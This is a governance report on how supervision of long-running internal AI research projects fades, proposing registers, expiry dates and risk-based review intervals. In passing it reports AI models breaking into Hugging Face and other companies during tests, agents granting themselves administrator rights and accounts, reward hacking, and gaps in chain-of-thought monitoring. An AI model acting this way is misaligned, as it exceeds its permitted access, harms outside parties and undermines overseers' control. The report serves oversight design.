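# Oversight of long-running, little-noticed AI research projects: how it erodes and how to keep it working

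## What long-running internal projects are, and why supervision of them fades

An internal project is a piece of research, training, evaluation or tool-building that an AI company carries out but does not offer to outside users. Some internal projects end within days. Others continue for months or years after they are approved, and the people who should be watching them may start to look less often or less closely. A project's salience is how readily it comes to those people's attention. A model about to go on sale is highly salient because it has a launch date and customers waiting, while a set of tests that engineers have run every week since last year has very little salience.

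The nearest term in the literature is "internal deployment", which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. "Internal project" is broader because it also includes training and testing before deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly lists research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages.

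OpenAI has disclosed two examples. One is a training run for a research model about as large as its commercial GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained the model to be persistent and to work with other AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools). In July 2026, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company never meant to release the model, and only a few staff used it. The same report describes ExploitGym, a standing evaluation programme that measures whether a model can find and exploit security holes in software. OpenAI ran it with the usual blocks on dangerous activity switched off so that the score would reflect the model's full ability. Such a programme has no natural end because there is always another model to test.

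An internal coding agent is the hardest of these to think of as a project, because it soon becomes part of how everyone works. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that a company may let such an agent read its private code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which it would allow a customer-facing chatbot to do. They also cite Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who said AI wrote about 90% of the company's code.

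### Who supervises the work

The closest supervisor is the team lead, who hands out the work and sees the results first. OpenAI has published details of its oversight above the team level. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. Leadership also appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms and may decide without the group, which in the framework's words cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

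Most of this oversight begins when a release approaches. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the board committee as overseeing major model releases. The *Preparedness Framework* also applies to significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they are a substantial step up in capability, and to models still in development, if forecasts suggest that they could pose a severe risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets round its overseers. A project that leads to no launch and no obvious jump in capability might therefore never come before the advisory group, which rules on doubtful cases only when somebody notices and refers them.

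Stix and colleagues call the neglect of internal deployment a blind spot. They argue that the most capable systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, where their most valuable use is to speed up AI research. Competition gives companies a reason to keep such systems to themselves, some perhaps permanently, while policymakers concentrate on systems released to the public. The argument about incentives is persuasive, but there is less support for the argument about what companies actually do, and they concede that there is no public evidence either way on whether companies use these systems with minimal scrutiny. The blind spot has shrunk since early 2025 but remains. According to Kwon and Casper, California's and New York's 2025 statutes both explicitly address internal use and require quarterly summaries, though neither defines "extensively", on which the duty depends.

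Even if a company assigns someone to watch an internal project, that person's attention tends to weaken when the work becomes routine, when it is remote from its overseers, or when nobody outside can see it.

### When the work becomes routine

An organisation's review committee, which approves projects and later decides whether they may continue, has limited time. The number of live projects tends to grow, because ending one takes a decision that nobody is pressing for. Suppose a committee meets for four hours a month and reviews every project once a year. It can spend 24 minutes on each project if there are 120, but only six minutes if there are 480.

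AI tools also give reviewers more work to check. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts, where an employee of a leading AI company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. No reviewer will read a thousand environments as closely as ten. Participants expected human oversight of AI research to decline as AI does more of the research, with people able to follow fewer of the results and having less time to check them, though they disagreed widely on how fast this would happen.

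Habituation weakens review even when reviewers have enough time. A reviewer who has opened the same file eight times and found nothing expects to find nothing the ninth time. That expectation is partly justified, but how much depends on how thorough the earlier reviews were. Suppose a project has a one-in-ten chance of hiding a serious problem. If each review would notice the problem 80% of the time, three clean reviews reduce that chance to below one in a thousand. If each would notice it only 10% of the time, three clean reviews reduce it only to about 7.5%. In both cases, the file shows three reviews with no findings. These figures also assume that each review is a fresh look and that the project has not changed in between, which is optimistic for work that lasts years. Rubber-stamping, or approving without an examination that could have led to refusal, therefore builds up a record that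 later reviewers can mistake for evidence of safety.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known account of how this happens to careful people. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joint, and its designers had assumed that gas would not damage them. Engineers first found damage after a flight in 1981, analysed it, concluded that the margin was still adequate, and flew again. When damage recurred, they had a precedent, and each time they slightly widened the range they considered acceptable, until they came to expect what had once been a sign of failure. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers and managers she studied mostly followed the rules, filing the required analyses and passing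 them up through the required reviews, and she found no point at which anyone knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

She studied a single case and reconstructed it knowing how it ended, so we cannot learn from it how often normalisation leads to disaster and how often engineers are right that a defect is tolerable. But the mechanism she describes is specific enough to look for elsewhere. In AI research, an obvious candidate for normalisation is reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers intended. OpenAI describes it as a common problem in training and evaluation. Staff who see it in run after run could easily stop treating it as a reason to halt one.

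### When the overseers are far away

Remote work may be in another office, but more often it is organisationally distant from its overseer. The overseer reads one colleague's summary of a run that another colleague started, or the run continues overnight with nobody watching. Vaughan saw this at NASA as well. She used the term "structural secrecy" for the way specialisation, layers of management and ever shorter briefings can keep people from knowing things that no one is hiding from them.

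Overseers make up for the distance by trusting whoever writes the summary. Kwon and Casper observe that companies accept weaker safeguards on internal systems partly because the users are employees rather than anonymous members of the public. Some staff work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. This trust is reasonable, and a laboratory could hardly run without it. But an overseer can trust a colleague completely without knowing whether a project matches what the committee approved, and after a year of small changes the colleague may not know either.

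Staff turnover makes this worse. When a committee approves a project on condition that, for example, the model has no internet access, often only two or three people remember why. Their successors know the project was approved but not what worried the committee. Safety staff at OpenAI have changed posts quickly. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), from the technology news site TNW, relays a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. It is less disputed that the head of safety left in July 2026 and that the head of preparedness moved to other work after about five months in the role. The article also gives the case for moving risk specialists into the teams that build the models, which may well bring them closer to the engineering. But the reason for a committee's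 condition can still be forgotten unless someone wrote it down.

### When nobody outside can see it

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a 1984 paper by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways the US Congress supervises federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines some of an agency's activities on its own initiative, through hearings or field visits, for example. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what an agency does, complain about it and seek a remedy, and it steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that critics who accused Congress of neglecting oversight were looking only for patrols. They thought legislators were sensible to prefer alarms, because patrols take up time on conduct that harms nobody and, since they cover only a sample, miss violations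 that an injured citizen would have reported.

The preference makes sense only if someone is close enough to notice early signals of trouble. For public AI products, Kwon and Casper list user reports, analysis by independent researchers, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors as sources of these signals, and find that internal deployment produces no such signals. Information leaves the company when the company chooses to release it. Regulators then need information to decide where to use the powers that would get them information. One federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined would let officials demand a company's code and model weights, but officials would first have to know which company to investigate.

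Employee reports are the main remaining warning of problems. Anyone at OpenAI can report a suspected breach of the *Preparedness Framework* or ask for a summary of test results, and California's law protects some whistleblowers. But people can report only what they know about, and a research model with only a few users leaves few people who could complain, most of whom want the project to succeed.

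That leaves patrols, which go where their planners believe the danger lies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Such a patrol misses low-salience projects. OpenAI has since widened the monitoring. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) should continue without structured safety documentation. Two months later, OpenAI opened a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that places assessors from four outside organisations inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than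 the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders.

### Borrowing evidence from medicine

Nobody appears to have measured this erosion directly inside an AI company. A researcher would need dated approvals, the repeat reviews that followed, and an independent record of what the projects were doing, and companies do not routinely publish these. Toner and colleagues found that outside knowledge of how companies automate AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosure. OpenAI's fullest account came after an accident, so it is a poor guide to how ordinary projects fare.

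Medicine has a much longer record. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve and follow research on human subjects. Hospitals and universities usually run their own boards, which have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Congress wrote the system into law in 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had followed some 400 Black men with syphilis for forty years without treating them. A government panel had reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue, and it ended only after a newspaper reported on it in 1972. Since then, IRBs have spent decades re-examining studies they had already approved, in many cases every year, and federal inspectors have documented where the boards fall short. Of all the available evidence, this record is the closest to the task of an AI company's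 review committee.

Workload, habituation and deference to colleagues probably affect AI oversight as they do medical oversight, since people do the reviewing in both. Rates and intervals from medicine apply much less well. An IRB can refuse or suspend a study, whereas OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations. A clinical trial follows a written protocol, and investigators ordinarily need approval to change it. Kwon and Casper describe internal AI systems that staff retrain and reconnect continuously, with no release cycle to separate one version from the next. Patients also know that they are in a trial, and can complain or leave. Most of the people an internal AI project might harm don't know about it, as Hugging Face's users didn't.

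Unlike a drug, an AI model might also interfere with its own trial. One of the risks OpenAI says it is researching is that a model will deceive its overseers or sabotage its safeguards. But work on computers can leave a far more complete record than work on a hospital ward. As one safeguard, OpenAI proposes logging every action an agent takes in a database that nobody can edit, which would give reviewers better evidence than a colleague's summary.

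## Keeping a complete list of projects

A complete log of an agent's actions helps a reviewer only if the reviewer knows the project exists. Review committees work from a list. Somebody checks which projects are due for review, asks their leaders for papers and puts the projects on an agenda. A project that isn't on the list never comes up for review, so the committee's record can show no missed or failed reviews even if a fifth of the company's research goes unexamined.

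The project register lists every live project with its owner, scope and expiry date. Permission for a project ends on that date unless someone renews it. Most companies already have partial lists in their budgets, job schedulers and staff charts, but the people who know about an unlisted project rarely have a reason to add it.

### How projects go missing

In July 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that government staff had found vials of smallpox virus in an unused part of a storage room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Maryland. International agreements allowed only two laboratories to hold the virus, one in Atlanta and the other in Siberia. The vials seemed to date from the 1950s, before those agreements. Their laboratory had passed from the NIH to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1972, and staff found the vials only because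 they were preparing to move the laboratory. The CDC later found that virus from two of the six vials could still grow. There is no sign that anyone had hidden them. Either the vials' age or the laboratory's change of owner might have been enough to keep them off the list of smallpox stocks.

AI projects could disappear in both ways. A company that introduces a register will naturally ask for new proposals, and so could miss an evaluation that engineers have already run every week for two years. When a team breaks up, its scheduled jobs may carry on under an account that nobody in the successor team recognises.

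Staff may also leave work off the list because they think of it as "just testing" that comes before a project. Yet Hugging Face's systems suffered a real break-in during what OpenAI regarded as a test. The rules requiring US federal agencies to list their uses of AI try to close this gap. Agencies must include pilots, as well as uses they dropped within the past year, according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology.

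Other projects split off from approved work. IRB officials described a version of this, which they called "protocol creep," for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards: Their Role in Reviewing Approved Research* (1998), which drew on interviews with about 75 boards. In protocol creep, the number of subjects, the dose or some other part of a study goes beyond what the board approved. In an earlier inquiry, the inspectors had found researchers who implanted a medical device in three times the approved number of people. If such drift continues long enough, the new part becomes a separate project that no committee has seen. AI research makes splitting easier. Kwon and Casper note that staff can copy internal systems as well as change them continuously. An agent with permission to start training runs might also begin a line of work that no person had proposed.

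### What to record

A usable register needs only a few fields, but some of them are easy to overlook.

| Field | What to enter |
| --- | --- |
| Owner | One named person and a deputy |
| Purpose and scope | What the work is for, and which models, data, tools and network access the committee approved |
| Safeguards switched off | Which ones, why, and what protects outsiders instead |
| Conditions | Each condition of approval, with the worry behind it |
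| Parent project | The approved work from which this project grew, if any |
| Dates | First approval, last review, expiry |
| Status | Running, paused or ended |
| Monitoring | Which automatic monitors cover the work |
| Traces | Cost codes, computing accounts, credentials and storage that the project uses |

The traces field lets someone outside the team check the rest of the entry. The status field, for example, often shows only what the owner last reported. The HHS Office of Inspector General described a medical study that continued for six weeks after its institutional review board had suspended it. In an AI company, a clerk could catch similar cases by looking for computing charges on projects marked "paused" or "ended".

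A short form may be better, because people leave fields blank when they can't see who will use the answers. When auditors examined the AI list of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, more than a quarter of the entries left out how the agency would benefit.

### Choosing what counts as one project

A company could list its work by team, model, training run or purpose. Listing by team is easiest because there are few teams and each already has a manager and a budget. But a single team may have a dozen projects with very different risks, and its entry no longer describes the same work after the next reorganisation.

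Listing projects by model fits companies' safety rules, which tend to set thresholds by what a model can do, but a single entry per model would hide how differently the same model can behave from one setting to another. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's public products.

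Training runs have exact start and end times and match the computing bills. The software that launches a run can also create its entry, so nobody has to remember to. However, there may be far too many runs for a committee to consider one by one, and a list of training runs leaves out evaluations and internal tools. The Hugging Face break-in happened during evaluations, although OpenAI traced some of the behaviour back to training.

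Listing projects by purpose most closely matches what a committee approves, and scope drift is hard to see without a recorded purpose. US agencies list their AI this way. At the IRS, for example, a "use case" is an application of AI to a particular business need. The weakness of this method is that project owners write their own descriptions, and a description like "improving coding ability" could cover almost anything an AI company does.

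The main entries should probably still be organized by purpose, with software listing the models and runs under each one. The company then needs a rule for when existing work requires a new entry. Switching off a safeguard should require one, as should gaining a tool or network connection that the committee did not consider. Teams also have to count projects the same way, or the total will mean very little.

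### Checking the list against other records

A better way to find unregistered projects is to start with records that project leaders don't control and check whether the work in them is registered. Asking leaders whether they have registered everything will miss those who never thought they had a project.

*Institutional Review Boards: Promising Approaches* (1998), a companion report from the same HHS inspectors, describes how the IRB at the University of California, San Diego did this. Every week it searched for new publications that had the subject heading "human" and an author's address containing "Diego" or "Jolla" (for La Jolla). Software compared the wording of each publication with the projects in the board's database and ranked the most likely matches. The board then wrote to the researcher to confirm any plausible match, or asked the researcher to get in touch if there was none.

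The search identified 132 recent publications, and the board had no record of receiving 13 of the studies, about one in ten. The researchers behind those 13 received counselling. Others began sending in their abstracts before the weekly search could find them. This may have been more useful than finding the 13 studies, since publication comes too late to protect the people in a study. The one-in-ten figure comes from a single university, was not audited by the inspectors, and excludes unpublished studies.

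AI companies keep much of their internal work unpublished, so a literature search would miss a lot of it. Computing bills and access logs are better sources. Any large run appears in computing charges within days or weeks. Access logs for model weights and internal datasets can reveal smaller projects, including some that use another team's computing allocation. Papers, patents and internal talks are still worth searching because they describe the purpose of the work, which bills don't.

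Logs are less useful when projects share credentials, because a request under a shared credential doesn't by itself identify the project behind it. According to OpenAI, many of its research workloads before the incident used the same credential for Artifactory, an internal server that supplies software packages. OpenAI withdrew the credential from new workloads in July 2026 as a security fix, but separate credentials would also make a register easier to check. By the time of that fix, agents had obtained administrator rights on the server and created user accounts for themselves, so the records need to be kept where neither a project's staff nor its models can alter them.

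### Estimating how many projects are missing

Matching records against the register also gives a rough estimate of how many projects appear in neither. The method comes from ecology, where biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. The share of marked fish in a second catch indicates what share of the population the first catch contained.

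Take an invented AI lab whose register holds 120 projects. An auditor uses its computing bills to draw an independent sample of 50 projects and finds that 40 of them are on the register. The register seems to cover 40 out of 50 projects, or 80%, so the estimated total is:

120 × 50 / 40 = 150

About 30 projects are therefore missing. The auditor has found ten of them, which leaves around 20 that neither list contains.

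This calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a registered project is just as likely to turn up in the sample as an unregistered one. That may not be true in practice, because large, well-funded projects tend both to get registered and to run up conspicuous bills, while a small side project may do neither. The sample then contains too many registered projects, and the estimate of unregistered ones comes out too low. Suppose the lab has 60 unregistered projects, and the auditor's method picks up one in three registered projects but only one in six unregistered ones. The sample will again contain 40 registered and ten unregistered projects, so the auditor will again report 30 missing, half the true number.

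The estimate comes out too high if registered projects are less likely than unregistered ones to appear in the sample. If 20 of the 120 entries are for projects that have ended and no longer use computing time, only 100 are live, and the estimated total is 125, with 25 projects missing. Bad matching also inflates the estimate. If all 120 entries were live but five of the ten apparently unregistered projects were on the register under other names, the estimated total would fall to about 133, with 13 missing. San Diego's practice of writing to researchers to confirm matches would prevent much of this error.

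The estimate is also imprecise because a sample of 50 is small. A conventional 95% interval runs from about 15 missing projects to almost 60, though this is slightly too wide because the sample covers about a third of all the projects. Once the auditor has removed dead entries and confirmed the matches, any remaining bias will probably make the estimate too low, so it would be unwise to treat 30 as the worst case. It helps to sample projects rather than dollars, and to draw separate samples of large and small accounts.

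Even a rough estimate of the share of projects on the register can help a company decide where to focus its effort. Suppose the company's reviews catch 80% of the problems in the projects they examine, and problems are equally common on and off the register. If 80% of projects are registered, the committee will find 64% of all problems. Improving the reviews until they catch 90% would raise that to 72%. Registering the missing projects would raise it to 80% without any change to the reviews, if the committee had time for the extra work.

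### How complete government lists have been

US federal agencies offer the largest public test of whether organisations can list their own AI work. An executive order of December 2020 required them to publish inventories, and Congress put the duty into law two years later. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 23 civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which about 200 were in operation. Only five gave full information for every entry. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, such as omitting the stage a use had reached, and two included things that turned out not to be AI. These faults are mostly in entries that agencies did make, so they don't show how many uses were left out.

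Progress since then has been uneven. GAO still found gaps in the newer inventory that the homeland security department sent it in 2024. The IRS list grew from ten uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). Some of that growth must be new activity and some may be better listing, but the totals don't show how much of each. GAO's auditors also read documents and interviewed officials to look for missing entries, and found that the IRS had left out several AI tools obtained under contract to help build criminal cases. Evidently, projects can also go missing when an agency buys a tool from a supplier. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to set up a process for checking the quality of entries.

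The Small Business Administration did much worse. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report from May, found that the agency had not consistently published its AI uses. FedScoop reports that the agency had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021 but complied with the reporting law only in spring 2026. It did have an internal list of 21 uses from 2024. Officials told GAO that by March 2025 each of these had been retired, paused or never deployed. According to ExecutiveGov, Senator Joni Ernst wrote to the agency in 2024 to ask why it had not reported uses that it had acknowledged in public. She was doing manually what San Diego's software did, using public statements instead of journal articles.

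Exemptions shrink the public lists further. The Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory, GAO notes, and 65 of the IRS's 126 AI uses were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research and development. The research and development exemption would be a serious problem for a private AI company's register, since nearly everything on it falls into that category.

The law requires agencies to compile these lists, and outside auditors check them. A company register without either safeguard could easily be less complete. But an AI company's projects automatically leave far more traces than a government office's do, and its engineers could do most of the matching with software.

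### Which internal work OpenAI monitored

A project can be listed and still go unmonitored. OpenAI knew it was running ExploitGym but was not covering it with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) explains that this monitoring had covered many of the company's frontier reinforcement-learning runs and a large majority of its internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the incident occurred. OpenAI's technical report adds that the monitoring effort had concentrated on coding rather than research.

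OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its newer Astra-class models, which may be capable of severe cyberattacks, the requirement also covers any other work in which the model can use tools. The company calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the calculation after studying the incident, and a known attack is easier to catch than a new one.

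The requirement doesn't cover tool use by weaker models, though OpenAI's stated goal is to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. Nobody can tell whether a company has met a goal like that without a complete list of those workloads. OpenAI is also developing software to find and stop evaluations across the company by workload, agent or type of evaluation. The software will need accurate labels for each workload, which a register could supply.

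Anthropic has had the same gap. In July 2026, it acknowledged that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring and safety filters of the public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told journalists at a briefing that models inside AI companies often haven't been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

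Chan had published a paper the day before with coauthors including OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder of Anthropic. As Gioino points out, the paper concerns the future risk that AI will speed up its own development. The remarks about missing safeguards came from the briefing, so Chan's coauthors did not necessarily endorse them. Together with the two companies' admissions, the remarks are good evidence that internal work can run without the usual protections, but they don't show how often this happens.

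A company may have good reason to switch a safeguard off, as with ExploitGym, but the register should show the committee which safeguards are off and what the company has put in their place.

### What the law requires companies to list

Regulators also have trouble keeping a complete list of what they oversee. In 1998, the HHS Office of Inspector General could only estimate that the United States had between 3,000 and 5,000 institutional review boards (IRBs). The FDA typically learned of a board when a company applied to test a new drug or device, by which time the board had already approved the research. The agency acknowledged that not knowing how many boards there were made them harder to oversee.

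AI regulators may not learn of a company's internal projects, and the laws that Kwon and Casper examined, as they stood in January 2026, do little to change that. The EU's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, which gives companies a reason to describe internal work as research for as long as they can. Under a proposed US federal law, the government could enforce the rules only after a company had released a system to outsiders.

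The laws are also unclear about when a changed system needs a new report. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models decide for themselves whether a change is "material" enough to require reassessment. California and New York don't define which changes a company must disclose between its regular reports. New York does require developers to register, so the state at least knows which companies to ask. California has no such requirement, and New York's registration doesn't cover systems a developer uses internally.

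## Setting review dates, expiry dates and triggers

Every project on a register has an expiry date, so somebody has to choose that date and decide what happens if it passes unnoticed. An organisation can let each project continue until someone stops it, or make it stop unless someone renews it. The two rules lead to much the same result when everybody is paying attention, because reviewers can end a bad project under either. But if a committee fails to act because it is busy, divided or unaware of a project, the project keeps running under the first rule and stops under the second.

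The default also determines who has to make the case. If a project continues until someone stops it, a reviewer has to get it onto an agenda, collect evidence against it and tell colleagues to give up their work. If it ends unless renewed, the project's leader has to explain why it deserves more time. The leader is more likely to do this work than the reviewer, because the leader knows the project better and has more to lose.

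### The Tuskegee study and its 1969 panel

The US Public Health Service began the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1932 and expected it to last about six months. Its doctors then decided to follow the men until they died, which left the study with no end date. By the early 1950s, penicillin was widely available and had become the preferred treatment for syphilis. This greatly weakened any case there had been for watching the disease run its course, but no rule required anyone to approve the study again. The doctors even tried several times to prevent the men from getting treatment.

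In November 1966 Peter Buxtun, who interviewed patients with sexually transmitted diseases for the Public Health Service, filed an official protest against the Tuskegee syphilis study. The CDC ran the study by then, and its director, David Sencer, convened a panel of experts to consider the ethical concerns. The panel did not meet until 1969, and it decided that the study should continue. When the study ended in 1972, 74 of the men were still alive. At least 28, and perhaps more than 100, had died directly of advanced syphilis. A later government panel found the study "ethically unjustified".

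An expiry date would have forced a decision much earlier, for example in the first year that doctors could easily get penicillin. Because the study continued by default, no decision came until one employee complained and his superiors responded. But an expiry date doesn't ensure a good decision. The 1969 panel examined the study and chose to continue it, so it might well have signed a renewal too. It probably helps to ask reviewers whether they would approve the project today as a new proposal. The panel might have found it harder to approve a new study that withheld penicillin from men with syphilis than to let an existing one continue.

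### How permission lapses in medical research

Under US rules, IRB approval expires. HHS, the US health department, explained how this works in 2010 guidance that it says still reflects its general thinking. If a board has not renewed a study by its expiry date, approval ends automatically, with no grace period, whether the researcher or the board caused the delay. Researchers must then stop all work that involves human subjects, including analysis of data that identifies them, and may not enrol anyone new. Boards often send reminders, but HHS regards these as a courtesy and holds the researcher responsible for supplying the information needed for renewal on time.

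The main exception covers people already in the study, who may continue if that is in their best interests, for instance because the treatment is helping. The researcher can judge this at first but must ask the board to confirm it as soon as possible. An AI company would need a similar exception because some internal projects protect others. If permission for a monitoring tool lapses, for example, switching it off could be more dangerous than leaving it on. The exception should be narrow, and a team's wish to see its results shouldn't qualify.

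Good figures on how often IRB approvals lapse are hard to find, partly because HHS does not treat a lapse as a suspension and so does not normally require boards to report it. Staff at Ohio State University, interviewed for *IRB Devises Efficient, Time-Saving Annual Review Process* (2020), recalled few studies expiring but said the deadlines had caused a lot of stress. The university's system sends reminders 90, 45, 14 and seven days before a study expires. At Ohio State, at least, expiry dates seem mainly to get paperwork submitted on time and seldom to end a study.

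Work can continue after permission ends. HHS inspectors found one study still running six weeks after its board had suspended it, and any system that relies on a letter to stop work carries the same risk. AI companies can do better by attaching the expiry date to a project's computing accounts and credentials. The job scheduler would then block new runs after that date until somebody renewed the project.

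A rule that projects stop by default can also lose most of its effect if renewal becomes routine. The HHS guidance tells boards to start a repeat review by presuming that the study still meets the approval criteria, and to concentrate on new information. For a study that has only data analysis left, the researcher can email a one-sentence statement that the analysis is following the approved plan and there are no problems to report. The board's chair may then renew the study for a year without further deliberation. This is reasonable for low-risk analysis of old data. If a company renewed its riskier projects the same way, they would in effect continue until someone stopped them, even though the register gave them all expiry dates.

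### How long a problem goes unseen

Choosing an interval between reviews requires some idea of how good the reviews are. Suppose a company reviews a project every T months, and each review has a catch rate of p, meaning that it notices a problem that is present with probability p. If the problem is equally likely to begin at any time between two reviews, it waits T/2 months on average for its first review. If every review has the same independent chance of noticing it, the average number of reviews needed is 1/p. The first comes after T/2 months and each of the others adds T months, so the average time that the problem goes unseen is:

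T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

With quarterly reviews that each catch 20% of problems, a problem goes unseen for an average of 3 × (5 − 0.5), or 13.5, months. With yearly reviews that each catch 90%, the average is about 7.3 months. Each quarterly review would have to catch at least 34% of problems to do as well. But thoroughness can't fully make up for infrequent reviews, since even a perfect yearly review leaves a problem unseen for six months on average.

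The formula also applies when a committee spreads the same effort over more reviews. Suppose a yearly review catches 80% of problems, for an average delay of nine months. If the committee meets twice as often and spends half as long on each review, the average delay stays the same if the shorter reviews catch 50%. If they catch only 40%, it rises to 12 months. If they catch 60%, because reviewers find the most obvious problems early in their reading, it falls to seven. So the committee should review more often only if a shorter review catches well over half as many problems as a longer one.

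All these figures assume that misses are independent, meaning that a problem missed at five reviews is as likely as a new one to be noticed at the sixth. But some problems are much harder to see than others, for instance because the papers sent to the committee never mention them. Suppose that half of all problems have a 36% chance of being noticed at each quarterly review and the other half only 4%. The average catch rate for new problems is still 20%, but the average delay rises from 13.5 months to about 40. The easy problems take about seven months and the hard ones more than six years. If the papers don't mention a problem and reviewers read nothing else, they won't find it however often they meet. The formula is therefore best for comparing schedules, and its delays are likely to be too short. It also leaves out the time between noticing a problem and acting on it.

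### Sorting projects by risk

Since reviewers' time is limited, it makes sense to review dangerous projects more often than safe ones. The invented lab has 150 projects once it has registered the missing ones. Suppose it sorts them into three groups, and each review catches half of the problems present:

| Risk | Projects | Interval | Reviews a year | Average time a problem goes unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
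| High | 15 | 3 months | 60 | 4.5 months |
| Middle | 45 | 6 months | 90 | 9 months |
| Low | 90 | 12 months | 90 | 18 months |
| All | 150 | | 240 | |

Reviewing every project quarterly would take 600 reviews a year. Yearly reviews would cut that to 150, but problems in the most dangerous projects would then go unseen for 18 months on average. Even with 240 reviews a year, a committee that meets for four hours a month would have only 12 minutes for each. If staff handled the low-risk reviews and passed on only the doubtful ones, the committee would have about 19 minutes for each review it still had to do.

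HHS suggests that boards setting a review interval consider factors including the nature of the risks, how uncertain the board is about them, the researchers' experience and past compliance, and how fast the researchers expect to enrol people. Most of these have close equivalents in AI research. Uncertainty deserves particular attention there, because a project can look low-risk when nobody has yet tested what its model can do.

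The interval should also depend on why the committee thought the project was safe. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) divide the reasons into means, motive and opportunity. A company might argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm (means), that it is not inclined to (motive), or that access controls and monitoring would stop it (opportunity). Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about inability to stop holding first, since models keep improving. An approval that rests on a model's limited abilities should therefore expire early, even if the project looks harmless when it begins.

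When projects are sorted by risk, putting a high-risk project in the low-risk group raises the average time before anyone notices a problem from four and a half months to a year and a half. Project leaders have a reason to argue for the low-risk group, so somebody else should make the decision.

### The case for reviewing less

The revised Common Rule, the regulation on human research shared by US federal agencies, no longer requires yearly review for most minimal-risk studies that review boards approved from January 2019. According to the University of Pittsburgh, the change covers studies that qualify for a simplified review, have only data analysis left, or only collect follow-up data from patients' ordinary care. The board must release an eligible study from yearly review unless it records a valid reason not to. Researchers still have to get changes approved before making them, report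 problems and tell the board when they finish.

The main argument for this is that it saves time. If the invented lab stopped reviewing its 90 low-risk projects, it could shift more than a third of its reviews to projects where a problem could do more damage. It might also lose little, because reviewers seldom find much when they hurry through a safe project. HHS Office of Inspector General staff concluded in 1998 that boards' repeat reviews were often hurried and superficial. They considered this a serious national problem and wanted better reviews, but their finding can also be used to argue for fewer.

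Ohio State tried something in between. It began a pilot around 2015 with research outside the federal rules, replacing full repeat review with a short annual status report, and later extended this to eligible federally funded studies. The form asks about the status of the study, its progress and enrolment, which amendments the board has approved, and whether the researchers have changed anything without approval. Over three years, the university compared the status reports with full repeat reviews:

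- Staff took nine minutes on average to screen a status report, against 30 minutes for a full application.
- About 80% of status reports were complete on arrival, against 11% of full applications.
- The office approved 63% of status reports within five days, whereas some full reviews had taken weeks.
- The change saved 11 hours of staff time a week in 2019.

At these speeds, staff could screen the lab's 90 low-risk projects in 13.5 hours a year instead of 45. But the comparison measured workload, not how many problems each method caught. The process was likely to be faster because the short form is easier to complete and was used mostly for less risky studies. The system renewed complete reports automatically, with no questions for the researchers. The figures would look the same whether the studies had no problems or the form failed to reveal them.

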